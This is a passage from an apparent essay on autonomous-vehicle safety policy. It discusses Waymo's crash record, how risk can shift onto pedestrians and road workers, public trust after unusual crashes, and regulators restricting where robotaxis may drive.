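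Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, finds this argument compelling but also takes the opposing one seriously. The opposing argument uses a comparison with a new cancer drug, which its makers must still test properly even though people will die of cancer during the trial. The comparison works well for a company that has not yet shown its cars to be safe, but less well for Waymo on city streets, where outsiders can now check a large body of results.

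A lower death toll can still be unacceptable, depending on who dies. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and reduce annual American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen. The example shows that total deaths can fall while risk shifts to people who gained nothing from the technology, and that most of us would demand a fix however low the total was.

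Waymo's record doesn't show a transfer of risk on that scale, since crashes that injure pedestrians have fallen even more than injury crashes in general. Smaller transfers are still possible. Children at school buses, road workers and patients waiting for ambulances may face new risks from robotaxis, while the benefits go mainly to passengers and other road users. Regulators need separate figures for these groups to rule this out, because overall crash rates could hide it.

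Public trust is another reason to take odd failures seriously. Koopman (2024) suggests that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. This is a poor measure of danger because it ignores the crashes that the car avoided and the person would not have. But such judgements can affect whether a programme survives. Teoh and colleagues recall that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes. If a bizarre failure turns the public against a service that prevents serious injuries, that reaction could eventually cause much more harm than the crash itself.

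Regulators can restrict where a fleet drives instead of accepting every failure or banning all the cars. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, the cars could still drive on the city streets where they had a good safety record. A single car driving into a road crew could kill several people, and 271 million miles on other streets were no evidence that this wouldn't happen.
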